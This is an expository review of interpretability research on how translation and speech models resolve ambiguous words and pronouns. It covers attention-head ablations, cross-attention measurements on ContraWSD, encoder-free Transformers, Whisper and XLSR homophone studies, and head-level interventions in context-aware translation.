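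Many things improve together in early training, so this match in timing is weak evidence on its own. A head that always attends to the previous word would also appear to find cues, since the cue in these sentences always comes just before the noun. Rivière and Trott tested the heads in three ways.

At some stage of training, both heads in the 14M model gave the cue more attention than they usually gave the previous word, but only head 2 still did so at the end.

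With the cue further from "lamb", as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to "of". So head 2, which had attended most strongly to the cue when it was closer, was largely a previous-word head with some preference for adjectives.

Finally, they changed the cue's part of speech. In "He polished the case", the verb "polished" is the cue for the meaning of "case", and in "The glass was broken", the noun "glass" is the cue for the meaning of the verb "broken". In the 14M model, these sentences engaged almost entirely different heads, mostly in layer 6. The 410M model had several heads that attended to the cue in all these arrangements, including heads 7 and 14 in layer 1.

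For the ablations, Rivière and Trott set the query and key matrices of the chosen heads to zero. This makes all scores equal, so the softmax spreads the weight evenly, and in "She liked the marinated lamb" the cue would still get about a fifth. The head still passes on the value vectors but can no longer pick out the cue. In a second version, they replaced the matrices with their values from the first training step. They also ran both ablations on control heads from the same layers.

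| | 14M model | 410M model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads in total | 24 | 384 |
| Heads tested | 2 | 6 |
| Extra loss of *R*², matrices set to zero | 0.03 at the best layer | 0.001 averaged over layers |
| Extra loss of *R*², matrices from step 1 | 0.05 at the best layer | 0.001 averaged over layers |
| Effect at the model's best layer | clear | none |

The losses are averaged over training and measured relative to the control heads. They are large for the 14M model, given that its intact *R*² is only 0.15. Relative to the intact model, ablating the chosen heads lowered *R*² by 21 percentage points more than ablating the controls when the matrices were zero, and by 33 points more when they came from step 1. So in this model, the two heads bring in context that the noun's hidden state depends on.

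In the 410M model, the ablations mainly affected the first twelve layers. By the last layers, including layer 24, where the intact model does best, ablating the chosen heads made no more difference than ablating the controls.

Rivière and Trott suggest redundancy as the explanation. With 384 heads, several may bring the same cue to the same noun, so the others can compensate if one is removed. The recovery in later layers fits this, since the noun can attend to "marinated" again in each layer. Kadem and Zheng warn that redundancy makes such experiments hard to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect and both seem unimportant, but removing both might be disastrous. They cite earlier work on BERT in which most of the 144 heads could be removed individually with little effect.

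Redundancy among heads could plausibly explain the small effects, but the effects don't prove it. Rivière and Trott chose the six heads because they followed the cue across all the sentence types, and they acknowledge that other heads may matter more for the original sentences. A larger model may also be able to extract the cue from a five-word sentence with attention spread evenly across the words. Disabling progressively more of the heads that attend to the cue would help separate these explanations. If redundancy is the reason, performance at layer 24 should change little at first, then fall quickly once few of these heads remain.

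The location of the heads also varies between training runs. Rivière and Trott repeated the attention analysis on nine versions of the 14M model, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Disambiguation improved at about the same time in all of them, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

They also don't show whether these heads have anything to do with ambiguity itself. A head that links "marinated" to "lamb" may also link it to "pork", which has no second sense to rule out.

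## What the decoder attends to when it translates an ambiguous noun

Self-attention can bring *Kasse* into the hidden state at *Schlange* before the decoder produces any words. The decoder could still attend to *Kasse* directly through cross-attention. In 2018, a year before their probing study, Tang and colleagues tested for this by measuring the attention weights at the step where a model translates an ambiguous noun. They reasoned that if the decoder gets the cue this way, it should put less weight on an ambiguous noun than it puts on other words when translating them, and more on the context.

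### Attention and word alignment

Two studies from 2017 showed that cross-attention only loosely matches word alignment, which links each word of a translation to the source words it translates. Many researchers had treated cross-attention as a softer version of alignment.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared the attention of recurrent German-English models with manual alignments of 508 sentence pairs. On average, only 54% of the weight fell on the aligned words. The share was 68% when the model produced a noun and 49% when it produced a verb. For nouns, 10% of the remaining weight went to adjectives and numbers attached to a noun, which could include a cue such as *giftige* in *die giftige Schlange*. Another 16% went to punctuation, which is unlikely to help.

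Attention that differs from the word alignment isn't necessarily a mistake. By Ghader and Monz's measure, it differed almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, yet the models predicted verbs better. However, their encoder read only from left to right, so the hidden state at a noun couldn't contain cues from later words. Attending to other source words is therefore likely to help the decoder more in such a model than in one whose encoder reads both ways.

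In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared attention with the word alignments from fast-align, a program that learns alignments from translated text. In five of six language directions, the source word with the most attention was the one fast-align chose for 72.5% to 78% of output words. From German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In their example, the attention was off by one position throughout, although the system translated well. They knew of no intuitive explanation. One possibility is that a recurrent encoder also stores a word's content in neighbouring hidden states, so the decoder can read it from there.

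Koehn and Knowles also suggested that a decoder translating a verb may attend to the verb's subject and object because they help disambiguate it. Tang and colleagues tested the same idea on nouns.

### The 2018 experiment

A recurrent model and a Transformer were trained on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs. Both had eight layers, and the Transformer had eight cross-attention heads in each decoder layer.

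Both models then translated 6,330 sentences from ContraWSD. Tang and colleagues had left out sentences in which the ambiguous noun was split into several tokens. They used fast-align to find the output word that corresponded to the noun, and checked it against lists of right and wrong translations. This gave the translation scores reported earlier, 76.3% for the recurrent model and 82.3% for the Transformer. In another 8% to 10% of sentences, fast-align found no counterpart for the noun, or the word it found was on neither list. The researchers read these cases and found that 41% were correct, which is why the corrected scores are higher.

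Tang and colleagues mainly measured the attention weight on the source noun at the step that produced the noun's translation. The recurrent model has one such weight per noun, but the Transformer has 64, eight in each layer. For the Transformer, they took the largest weight in each layer and averaged these over the layers.

They compared the attention weight on ambiguous nouns with the weight on all tokens (excluding pieces of split words) and on all nouns. The second comparison is fairer because Ghader and Monz had found that attention is unusually concentrated for nouns. If the decoder gathers the cue to an ambiguous noun's meaning from the surrounding words, the ambiguous nouns should have had the lowest weight of the three groups.

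| Average weight on the word being translated | Recurrent model | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous nouns | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| All nouns | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| All tokens | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Ambiguous nouns received the highest attention weights. Their lead over other nouns is only 0.01 in the recurrent model, and without error margins it's safest to treat that as no difference. In the Transformer the lead is 0.05, and ambiguous nouns ranked first in every layer. Tang and colleagues concluded that attention is not the main way translation models bring in context for word sense, and suggested that the encoder's hidden states already contain that context.

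### From layer to layer

The Transformer's attention weights differed greatly between layers, which the average doesn't show. In the first decoder layer, most ambiguous nouns got a weight below 0.1. The weights then rose until the fifth layer, which had the most weights above 0.9. They fell after that, and in the eighth layer they were spread almost evenly from 0.1 to 1, so the decoder still concentrated on some nouns but gave others little weight. A second, six-layer Transformer showed the same pattern, peaking in the fourth layer.

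Tang and colleagues propose that the lower layers gradually align the output with the source, and the upper layers then collect information from related words. In their example sentence, *Stelle* can mean a job or a place, and the helpful context words are *garantiert* ("guaranteed") and *Leuten* ("people"). In layer 5, the decoder attended to the aligned source word for every word it produced. In layer 8, it also attended to *garantiert* and *Leuten* while producing "job". The recurrent model also translated *Stelle* correctly, but gave only a little weight to *Leuten*.

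The first half of this explanation needs correcting, because Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that the early decoder layers of a German-English Transformer attend to the source of the word the decoder has just produced. When the model had written "a" and was about to write "student", the early layers attended to *ein* and the later ones to *Schüler*. Early attention matched human alignments fairly well when compared with the previous output word, with an error rate of 29.8% in layer 2. The best later layer had an error rate of 47.7% for the next output word. So when a model has written "the" and is about to write "queue", a low weight on *Schlange* in layer 1 may only mean that this layer is attending to *die*. If so, the rise in that weight up to layer 5 is partly a move from one word to the next, rather than slow progress towards an alignment.

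The second half doesn't fit easily with the paper's main conclusion. If the upper layers attend to *garantiert* and *Leuten* while the decoder chooses "job", the decoder may be gathering the cue later than expected. It may also be collecting something else from these words, such as grammar, or confirming a sense that the encoder has already supplied, and one heat map isn't enough to tell which.

### Does the encoder have to hold the context already?

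Tang and colleagues also found that both models translated ambiguous nouns more accurately when they gave those nouns more attention. This supports their inference, because if the decoder depended on other words for the cue, one would expect accuracy to fall when the noun takes nearly all the weight.

At low attention weights, though, the relationship is partly an artefact. Below a weight of 0.3, many nouns had no recognised translation, and the analysis counted these as errors. Across all weights, such cases made up 28% of the recurrent model's errors and 34% of the Transformer's. A decoder that skips a noun has little need to attend to it, so a low weight may result from the omission and have nothing to do with choosing a sense. Fast-align errors can produce the same pattern. If fast-align links *Schlange* to the wrong English word, the weight at that step will probably be low and the check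 won't find "queue" there, even if the model wrote it elsewhere in a form missing from the lists.

Rare senses are another complication. More than 80% of both models' errors involved senses with fewer than 2,000 occurrences in training. A model can easily mistranslate such senses even when it places a high attention weight on the noun.

A more basic problem is that the experiment tests for *extra* attention to context. Suppose a decoder gives every noun a weight of 0.63 and spreads the rest over the sentence. With *Schlange*, some of the rest goes to *Kasse*, which settles the sense. With *Brot* ("bread"), the attention to context isn't useful. The average weights are identical, even though the decoder has picked up the cue it needs for *Schlange*. The hypothesis predicts a difference only if the decoder treats ambiguous nouns differently. Encoder self-attention did differ in this way in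 the 2019 study, where ambiguous nouns gave less weight to themselves than other nouns did.

Taking the maximum over heads also removes much of the evidence. If one head in a layer gives *Schlange* a weight of 0.9, while the other seven give it 0.1 and *Kasse* 0.9, the maximum for *Schlange* is 0.9. It would be the same if all eight heads had given *Schlange* 0.9, but the average here is only 0.2. Tang and colleagues plotted both maxima and averages and found the maxima more representative, but they published only the maxima.

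*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) tested a trained translation Transformer by removing heads from one type of attention at a time. With only a fifth of the heads left in the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, the model still reached a BLEU score of about 30, but removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads ruined its translations. Cross-attention therefore depends on many heads working together, and the most concentrated head in each layer is a poor summary of them.

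Even within a single head, the weight on the noun does not determine whether the ambiguity is resolved. In the earlier example with two numbers, a tenth of the weight on *Kasse* was enough to favour "queue". But if a head puts a weight of 0.74 on *Schlange*, whose value vector is (1, 1), and the rest on a full stop, whose value vector is (0, 0), the result is (0.74, 0.74), and the noun is as ambiguous as before.

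Translation models often attend to tokens whose value vectors are close to zero. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-English Transformer from five random starting points. Each time, the model shrank the value vectors of either the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop almost to zero, so attention to that token brought in hardly anything from the source. For 24% of the nouns it produced, the decoder gave these final tokens more than half its attention weight in the layer analysed. This tended to happen with words that were easy to predict from the translation so far, such as "gentlemen" after "ladies and". *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports the same concentration on the end-of-sentence marker, and also that the marker contributes almost nothing once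 the size of the vectors is taken into account.

When attention weight moves away from a noun, the decoder may be using a cue elsewhere in the source or relying on its own earlier output.

In speech models too, attention weights only partly reflect what the decoder takes from the encoder. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares the weights with saliency scores, which estimate how much each encoder hidden state affects the output. The weights captured only 52% to 75% of this relevance. Context mixing in the encoder can't explain the shortfall, since both measures apply to the encoder's final hidden states rather than the original input.

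The 2018 numbers therefore rule out one account, in which the decoder's most concentrated heads shift attention away from a noun because it is ambiguous. The decoder could still collect context for all nouns alike, or do so through its other heads. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about the encoder, since it didn't examine hidden states. Tang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the idea that the encoder has already stored the context had been speculation without experimental tests, so they trained the probe.

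### Measuring attention to the cue itself

Tang and colleagues measured the attention weight on the ambiguous noun and inferred how much was left for the context. Later studies marked the context words that resolve the ambiguity and measured their attention weight directly, though mostly for pronouns and grammatical gender rather than word sense.

Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, asked 20 professional translators to choose between two French translations of an English word and highlight the words that had helped them. They then trained a Transformer that also receives the five previous sentences, and calculated how much attention went to the highlighted words when it processed an ambiguous pronoun. For each type of attention, these are the results for the best head:

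| Type of attention | Weight on the highlighted words |
| --- | --- |
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 |
| Cross-attention | 0.13 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 |
| Equal weight on every word | 0.04 |

This is better evidence for the encoder than the 2018 averages, because a maximum over heads would show any cross-attention head that had specialised in finding the highlighted words, while an average could hide it. But a high weight on those words didn't mean that the model depended on them. Hiding them lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 75.1%, and hiding a random tenth of the context words lowered it almost as much, to 76.0%.

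In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) chose sentences in which the decoder's earlier output is unlikely to help it determine the noun's gender. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the Italian word for "librarian" has to be feminine, but the cue "she" comes later. They tested three pretrained models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. All three had at least one encoder head that gave the pronoun clearly more weight than an even spread would. OPUS-MT, the smallest, had one such head, in layer 2, while the larger NLLB-200 and mBART had several in deeper layers. The cross-attention heads showed no notable pattern.

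That is consistent with the encoder doing the mixing, but the analysis covers only pairs in which the model got both genders right. These were 6% of the pairs for OPUS-MT, 30% for NLLB-200 and 38% for mBART. Manna and colleagues didn't compare these successes with failures, and they caution that attention weights don't establish what caused a translation.

To find out which weights matter, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, changed them. They took one head at a time and forced it to give the cue a chosen share *C* of its attention. To do this, they replaced the cue's score before the softmax with

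$$\tilde{s}_{\text{cue}} = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\sum_{k \neq \text{cue}} e^{s_k}\right)$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* are the scores of the other tokens. (If the cue has several tokens, they share *C* equally.) Suppose the exponentials of the other scores add up to 3 and *C* is 0.99. The cue's new score is log 297, so the softmax gives it 297/300, or 0.99. The other tokens share the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as before.

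Mąka and colleagues tested OPUS-MT on choosing the right German pronoun for "it". Several cross-attention heads attended strongly to "it", but only two of the main ones affected accuracy when the researchers changed their weights. No cross-attention head gave much weight to the antecedent, the noun that "it" refers to. One encoder head did, and accuracy fell when they cut that weight to 0.01.

The largest effects came from the decoder's self-attention. Cutting one head's weight on the translated antecedent to 0.01 lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it to 0.99 improved performance by more than 5. But the translated antecedent is especially useful for pronouns. If "it" refers to a till, German needs *sie* because *Kasse* is feminine, a gender the English noun doesn't have. Yin and colleagues' translators also relied on the translated text for pronouns, highlighting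 about twice as many nouns in the French as in the English (2,952 against 1,550). For word sense, they highlighted far more in the English source (3,340 against 937). The decoder's earlier output is therefore probably less important for *Schlange* than for "it".

Mąka and colleagues also found a cross-attention head in OPUS-MT that normally gave the antecedent little weight. When they forced the head to attend to the antecedent, the model's accuracy improved. So the decoder could use a cue that it read directly from the source, even though the trained model seldom did so.

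## Models in which the decoder gathers the context

When the encoder's hidden state for *Schlange* already contains information from *Kasse*, the decoder has little context left to gather, so ordinary translation models don't show how well a decoder could gather it alone. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) tested this in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* by training models with no encoder. Their results, together with work on speech recognition and on pronouns, are the best evidence that a decoder can gather context itself.

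### Translation without an encoder

In an encoder-free Transformer, the decoder receives the source sentence as a list of embeddings, each with a position signal added. The decoder keeps its six layers of self-attention and cross-attention. No encoder mixes *Kasse* into the vector at *Schlange*, so the decoder has to gather that cue itself.

The decoder can gather context in steps. While the model is producing "queue", cross-attention in the first layer can add the embedding of *Schlange*, (1, 1) in the earlier example, to the decoder's state. The next layer computes its query from that state, so the query can match words that often occur with *Schlange*. If *Kasse* gets a weight of 0.5 and the rest goes to words whose vectors are close to zero, the layer adds 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1). The state becomes (1, 2), which favours "queue". With six layers, the decoder can attend to the source six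 times for every output word. The source vectors stay the same throughout, though. *Kasse* can also mean a health insurer, and in this model no layer resolves that ambiguity at the position of *Kasse* before the decoder attends to it.

| BLEU | With encoder | Without encoder | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnish-English | 18.9 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| German-English | 32.6 | 29.5 | 3.1 |
| Chinese-English | 20.9 | 18.5 | 2.4 |

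The encoder-free models kept 84% to 90% of the BLEU score. On Finnish-English, the encoder-free Transformer scored 15.9, the same as a recurrent model with both an encoder and attention.

Removing the encoder cut the model from 104.4 million parameters to 71.4 million, but the smaller size explains little of the drop in score. A Transformer with an encoder and only 64.3 million parameters still scored 18.2. The embeddings don't explain the drop either. When Tang and colleagues initialized the encoder-free model with embeddings from the full Transformer, its score rose to 16.2 at most.

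They then put encoder layers back, training a new model each time. One layer raised the Finnish-English score to 17.6, recovering 1.7 of the 3.0 points lost. Three layers gave 18.4 and six gave 18.9. In the probing study by the same researchers, most of the gain in word-sense accuracy also came at the first encoder layer.

The encoder-free model also had higher attention entropy than the full Transformer in every decoder layer, meaning that it spread its attention weight over more source words. Tang and colleagues interpret this as compensation for embeddings that contain no context. With an encoder present, the decoder concentrated on fewer words, as we would expect if those words' hidden states already held much of the context. The experiment therefore shows that cross-attention can gather context when nothing else does, but the entropy results suggest that it gathers less when the model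 has an encoder.

It is unclear how much of the loss concerns word sense, because BLEU covers the whole translation and the paper doesn't score ambiguous words separately. Some of the loss may have other causes. For example, Finnish words are long and often split into several pieces, and without an encoder the decoder also has to put the pieces together. Running the German-English model on ContraWSD would be a more direct test.

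The recurrent models seem to favour attention even more strongly:

| Finnish-English BLEU, recurrent models | With attention | Without attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With encoder | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Without encoder | 12.5 | 4.1 |

Removing attention lowers the score by 7.7 points, and removing the encoder lowers it by 3.4. Tang and colleagues take this as a hint that attention is more powerful than the encoder. That may be true of translation in general, but the comparison is weak evidence about where context is mixed in. A decoder without attention can't go back to individual source words, so it may lose information about the sentence, including words that were never ambiguous. Similarly, when the researchers removed the position signal from the encoder-free Transformer, leaving an unordered collection of words, its score fell from 15.9 to 7.1.

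Although each source vector in these models belongs to a single word, their attention maps are not consistently easier to read as word alignments. For German-English, the error rate against manual alignments in the best layer was 0.41 without an encoder and 0.43 with one, but for Chinese-English it was 0.46 without and 0.43 with. This mixed result makes sense if, without an encoder, the decoder has to attend both to the word it is translating, which counts as a correct alignment, and to cues such as *Kasse*, which count as errors.

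*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) points out that today's decoder-only translation systems encode the source with the same parameters that they use to produce the translation. Source words pass through all the layers and pick up context from earlier words. These systems are therefore not encoder-free in the same sense as the models above, though they may look like their descendants.

### French homophones in speech recognition

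In French, *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same. A speech recogniser transcribing *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books") has to predict the final *s* from the determiner *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*.

For *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings of this kind from Common Voice, a public set of spoken sentences. In 720 of them, the spelling of a noun depends on a determiner. In 257, the spelling of a verb depends on a pronoun, and in the other 23 it depends on a subject with its determiner.

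The study compared two families of speech recognition models, Whisper and XLSR. OpenAI's Whisper has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that generates the transcript one token at a time. The versions tested were base, small and medium, which have 6, 12 and 24 layers. XLSR-53 and XLSR-1 have a 24-layer encoder and no decoder. A final output layer turns the encoder's hidden states directly into text, so no part of the model takes earlier output as input.

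Mohebbi and colleagues kept only recordings in which all five models had transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly, which almost guarantees the result for XLSR. If the plural can't be heard in *livres*, an XLSR model can transcribe the word reliably only by mixing information about *les* into the hidden states at *livres*. Whisper's decoder can also use the *les* it has already written when it writes *livres*.

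They traced the cue by adapting value zeroing to sound. A word in these recordings lasts 369 milliseconds on average and takes up about 19 encoder positions, so they zeroed all the cue's positions together. To get the cue's share, they divided the resulting change at the ambiguous word by the total for all words in the sentence. They repeated the procedure on copies of the models with random weights.

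In XLSR-53, the cue's share was clearly higher than in the random copy, with peaks at layers 10, 12 and 15. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, it was about the same as in the random copy, except for a slight rise at layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The large contributions were in Whisper's decoder, where self-attention carried the written cue to the position of the ambiguous word. In *On y trouve un aéroport* ("There is an airport there"), for instance, the state for *trouve* depended noticeably on the written *On* at decoder layer 10. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and showed almost none of this.

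Probing the encoders for singular and plural gave matching results. In both XLSR models, accuracy jumped in the middle layers, most visibly at layer 10. In Whisper's encoders it rose gradually, with a jump at layer 20 in the medium version, where the cue's share also rises. Probes on the decoder were close to 100% accurate, but this is not evidence about context, because probes on a decoder with random weights also came close to 100%. The written forms *livre* and *livres* already differ, and Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the probe just recognised the word.

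They also removed the cue and recorded how much confidence each model lost in the correct spelling.

| What they removed | XLSR | Whisper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cue in the audio | Large drop | Little change |
| The cue in the written text so far | Does not apply | Large drop |
| Both | Does not apply | Large drop, about the same |

This is stronger evidence than the cue's share or the probes, because it concerns the model's output. When the written *les* disappeared, the spoken *les* was not enough to protect the spelling of *livres*, so Whisper's encoder had not stored the plural there in a form that the decoder relied on.

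When the researchers silenced *les* in the audio, they left it in the written text, so the information had already passed through the encoder once. The result shows only that the decoder doesn't need the cue from the audio a second time. To blank the written cue, they replaced it with a token for unknown words, which would rarely appear in Whisper's input in normal use. Some of the drop may come from this odd input, and blanking an unrelated word of the same length would show how much.

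The spoken forms also aren't always identical in context. Before a vowel, French speakers pronounce the normally silent *s* of a plural determiner or pronoun, so *ils ignorent* ("they don't know"), one of the paper's examples, has a *z* sound right before the verb. Part of the cue is then next to the ambiguous word or inside it, depending on where the software places the boundary, and an encoder could detect the plural without looking further back.

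Most importantly, the cue comes before the ambiguous word in all three types of sentence, but in other French sentences it comes after. *Leurs livres sont perdus* ("Their books are lost") and *Leur livre est perdu* ("Their book is lost") sound the same up to the verb, so a decoder about to write the first word has no written cue. It would have to get *sont* from the audio, either through cross-attention or because the encoder has already mixed it into the first word's representation. Whisper's encoder might gather much more of the context in these sentences.

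### What else Whisper's encoder does with context

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, later found that Whisper's encoder does use context in at least one situation. They generated 700 spoken sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences.

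They then used a form of activation patching. While the model transcribed one of these sentences, they replaced a single component's output with that component's output for white noise. If the component had biased the model towards "rice", this should restore "lice". Patching encoder components restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 sentences (85.0%), and patching decoder components did so in 126 (82.4%). Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder contributes to the bias and that the decoder doesn't make all contextual decisions.

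Together, the two kinds of patch restored 136 sentences, so either kind must have been able to restore 120 of them. The experiment therefore can't assign most of the errors to one part of the model. The test is also lenient, because the researchers tried every encoder and decoder component and apparently counted a sentence as restored if any of them worked. We would need to know how many correct transcriptions the same patches spoil.

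The results for "lice" and *livres* are compatible. When a sound could be either an *l* or an *r*, the encoder can use the neighbouring words to interpret it. The sound of *livres* is clear and only its spelling is uncertain, and the decoder handles spelling. Model size may also matter, since Mohebbi and colleagues found that the gap in probe accuracy between Whisper's encoder and decoder shrank as the models grew, and Glazer and colleagues used a larger version.

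The latter also trained probes to tell apart spoken words from different categories, such as fruits and clothing. Average accuracy over 66 pairs of categories peaked at 85.6% in the last encoder layer. This shows that the encoder represents something about meaning, but a probe can reach this accuracy by recognising individual words, so the result isn't evidence of context mixing.

They also fed the decoder hidden states from lower encoder layers, which it never receives in normal use. Given the states from layer 26 of 32 for a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". It evidently got the opening words from the audio, then continued from its own text when the audio became hard to read. This reliance on its own text would also explain why it takes grammatical number from the written *les*.

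Speech encoders can learn to separate homophones without training on text. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six encoders on 831 hours of spoken Dutch to predict masked stretches of audio. They took three recordings of words with the same pronunciation, two of which also had the same spelling, and checked whether those two had more similar hidden states. Many of the homophone pairs were like the French ones, such as the singular *brigade* and the plural *brigaden*.

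The encoders did this better than a model trained on sounds other than speech. In the Wav2Vec2 models, whose design is the basis of XLSR, information about words and grammar was concentrated around layer 7 of 12, again near the middle. De Heer Kloots and colleagues caution that speakers may pronounce homophones slightly differently, so the encoders may have relied partly on sound rather than context. If they did use context, then training an encoder to fill in missing audio is enough to make it mix contextual cues into its representation of a word, and Whisper's encoder is the exception because of how it was trained.

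Encoders that work with a decoder mix context too. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, cross-attention weights captured only about 50% of the relevance of the original audio, but more of the relevance of the encoder's final hidden states. The encoder had probably moved information between positions. The measurement covers all audio information, however, and much of the movement could be between neighbouring sounds.

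### Pronouns that refer to another sentence

When a pronoun's antecedent is in an earlier sentence, a model that translates one sentence at a time has to translate the pronoun without it. Context-aware models therefore also receive some of the previous sentences, usually both in the source language and in translation. In ContraPro, a test set for translating the English "it" into German, the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun in only 2,400 of 12,000 examples, and in the previous sentence in 7,075.

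Yin and colleagues measured how much this context helps people. Their translators saw different amounts of it before choosing a French translation:

| Previous sentences shown | Correct, pronouns | Correct, word senses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4% | 88.7% |
| One in English | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| One in French | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| One in each language | 93.6% | 87.1% |
| Five in each language | 95.9% | 88.7% |

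For pronouns, one French sentence of context helped slightly more than one English sentence. For word senses, no amount of previous text made a difference, presumably because the cue is usually in the same sentence as the ambiguous word. Some of the word-sense examples also came with the wrong previous sentences, which would hide a small benefit.

Yin and colleagues then used about 11,500 of the translators' annotations to train attention directly. Besides the usual penalty for wrong translations, they added one that grew as the model's attention from the pronoun moved away from the words the translators had highlighted. They applied this penalty to one version from the start and to another only after it had learned to translate.

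| | Ordinary training | Attention trained from the start | Attention trained afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 33.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| Pronouns in its own translations (F-measure, 0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Choosing the pronoun, 200 hand-made examples | 60.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| Choosing the word sense, 200 hand-made examples | 55.0% | 56.0% | 52.5% |
| Choosing the pronoun, annotated examples | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
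| The same, highlighted words hidden | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| The same, random words hidden | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

The last three rows show that both models with attention training, unlike the ordinary model, depended much more on the highlighted words than on random ones. Hiding the highlighted words lowered the last model's score by almost 32 points. So a model can learn to depend on a cue it previously used only weakly. Training on pronouns didn't help with word senses, though, where the changes of one to three points amount to just a few sentences.

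The pronoun score was nearly the same whichever attention the researchers trained. For the model that had first learned to translate, it was 0.48 with encoder self-attention, 0.47 with cross-attention and 0.48 with decoder self-attention. If any of the three can provide the cue, which one a model relies on reflects its training more than any limit of the architecture.

The ordinary model's accuracy also suggests how the encoder and decoder divide the task. The model chose the right pronoun 65.3% of the time with all previous sentences hidden, 65.5% with only the French ones visible, 70.6% with only the English ones, and 82.5% with both. The French context added almost nothing on its own, but it added about 12 points when the English was also visible. We would expect this if the encoder used the English to work out what "it" refers to and the decoder then looked up that noun's gender in the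 French. However, hiding whole sentences is a crude intervention, and nobody has traced these two steps in this model.

According to *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024), models that read the previous and current sentences as one text relied more on the highlighted antecedents than models with a separate encoder for the previous sentences.

### Changing single attention heads

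The head-by-head experiments of Mąka and colleagues support a large role for the decoder. When they repeated their OPUS-MT analysis on NLLB-200, the most influential heads were again in decoder self-attention.

NLLB-200 also has at least four encoder heads that gave a lot of attention from the pronoun to its antecedent when the model translated into French, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers forced any of them to give the antecedent almost no attention or almost all of it. From an attention map alone, these heads would have looked like the mechanism for resolving pronouns. They may serve another purpose, or they may be redundant, as the heads in the larger Pythia model may have been. Accuracy on French pronouns also had little room to improve, since the model was already right 92% of the time with one previous sentence.

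A decoder predicts *Kasse* at one position and reads it at the next, and the hidden states at both positions contain information about the noun. The influential decoder heads mostly attended to these two positions, and most heads used only one of them. The strongest head in OPUS-MT used the position where the decoder predicted the noun.

Mąka and colleagues then trained that head to attend more to the antecedent, using 8,347 examples and adjusting only the head's query and key parameters.

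| OPUS-MT version | Before | Head forced to attend to the antecedent | Head trained to do so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No previous sentences | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| One previous sentence | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Three previous sentences | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% |

The first row covers only pronouns whose antecedent is in the same sentence, so its scores aren't comparable with the others. Training added 5 points in the first version and 3 to 4 in the others, while BLEU on ordinary text stayed almost the same. With three previous sentences, training achieved less than half the gain from forcing. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few distant antecedents, or that the hidden states lacked the information needed to find them.

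All these scores depend on human translations of the earlier text. A deployed model has to use its own translations, which contain mistakes, so the decoder's context is a less reliable source of cues than in these experiments. For the ordinary model of Yin and colleagues, BLEU fell from 33.5 with human translations of the previous sentences to 29.0 with its own.

In the follow-up *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four decoder-only language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Testing every head for every pair of words would have taken thousands of runs per model, so they computed a gradient for each attention weight. The gradient estimates how a small increase in the weight would affect the model's preference for the right word over the wrong one. They then tested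 mainly the 3% of cases with the highest values, which let them cover 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity.

Again, many heads attended strongly to the relevant word without affecting accuracy. The researchers considered whether these heads were already contributing as much as they could, in which case reducing their attention should have lowered accuracy. But when they varied the attention of two heads in EuroLLM 1.7B from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy did not change significantly. They suspect that these heads are redundant, because other heads attend to the same words.

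EuroLLM 1.7B started at 83.1% on ContraPro with one previous sentence, and training one head at a time still added between 1.0 and 2.7 points. The three largest gains came from training a head to attend to the antecedent in the German translation. The smallest came from training a head to attend to the English pronoun, although forcing that head had given the largest gain of all, 3.6 points.

Forcing some attention heads to attend to the relevant words improved accuracy on several kinds of ambiguity, but this doesn't mean that training a model on one kind makes it better at another. *You Are What You Train* (Maka et al., 2025) varied the share of context-dependent examples in the training data of encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and found no transfer between types of ambiguity. We should therefore be careful about applying findings on pronouns to word senses.

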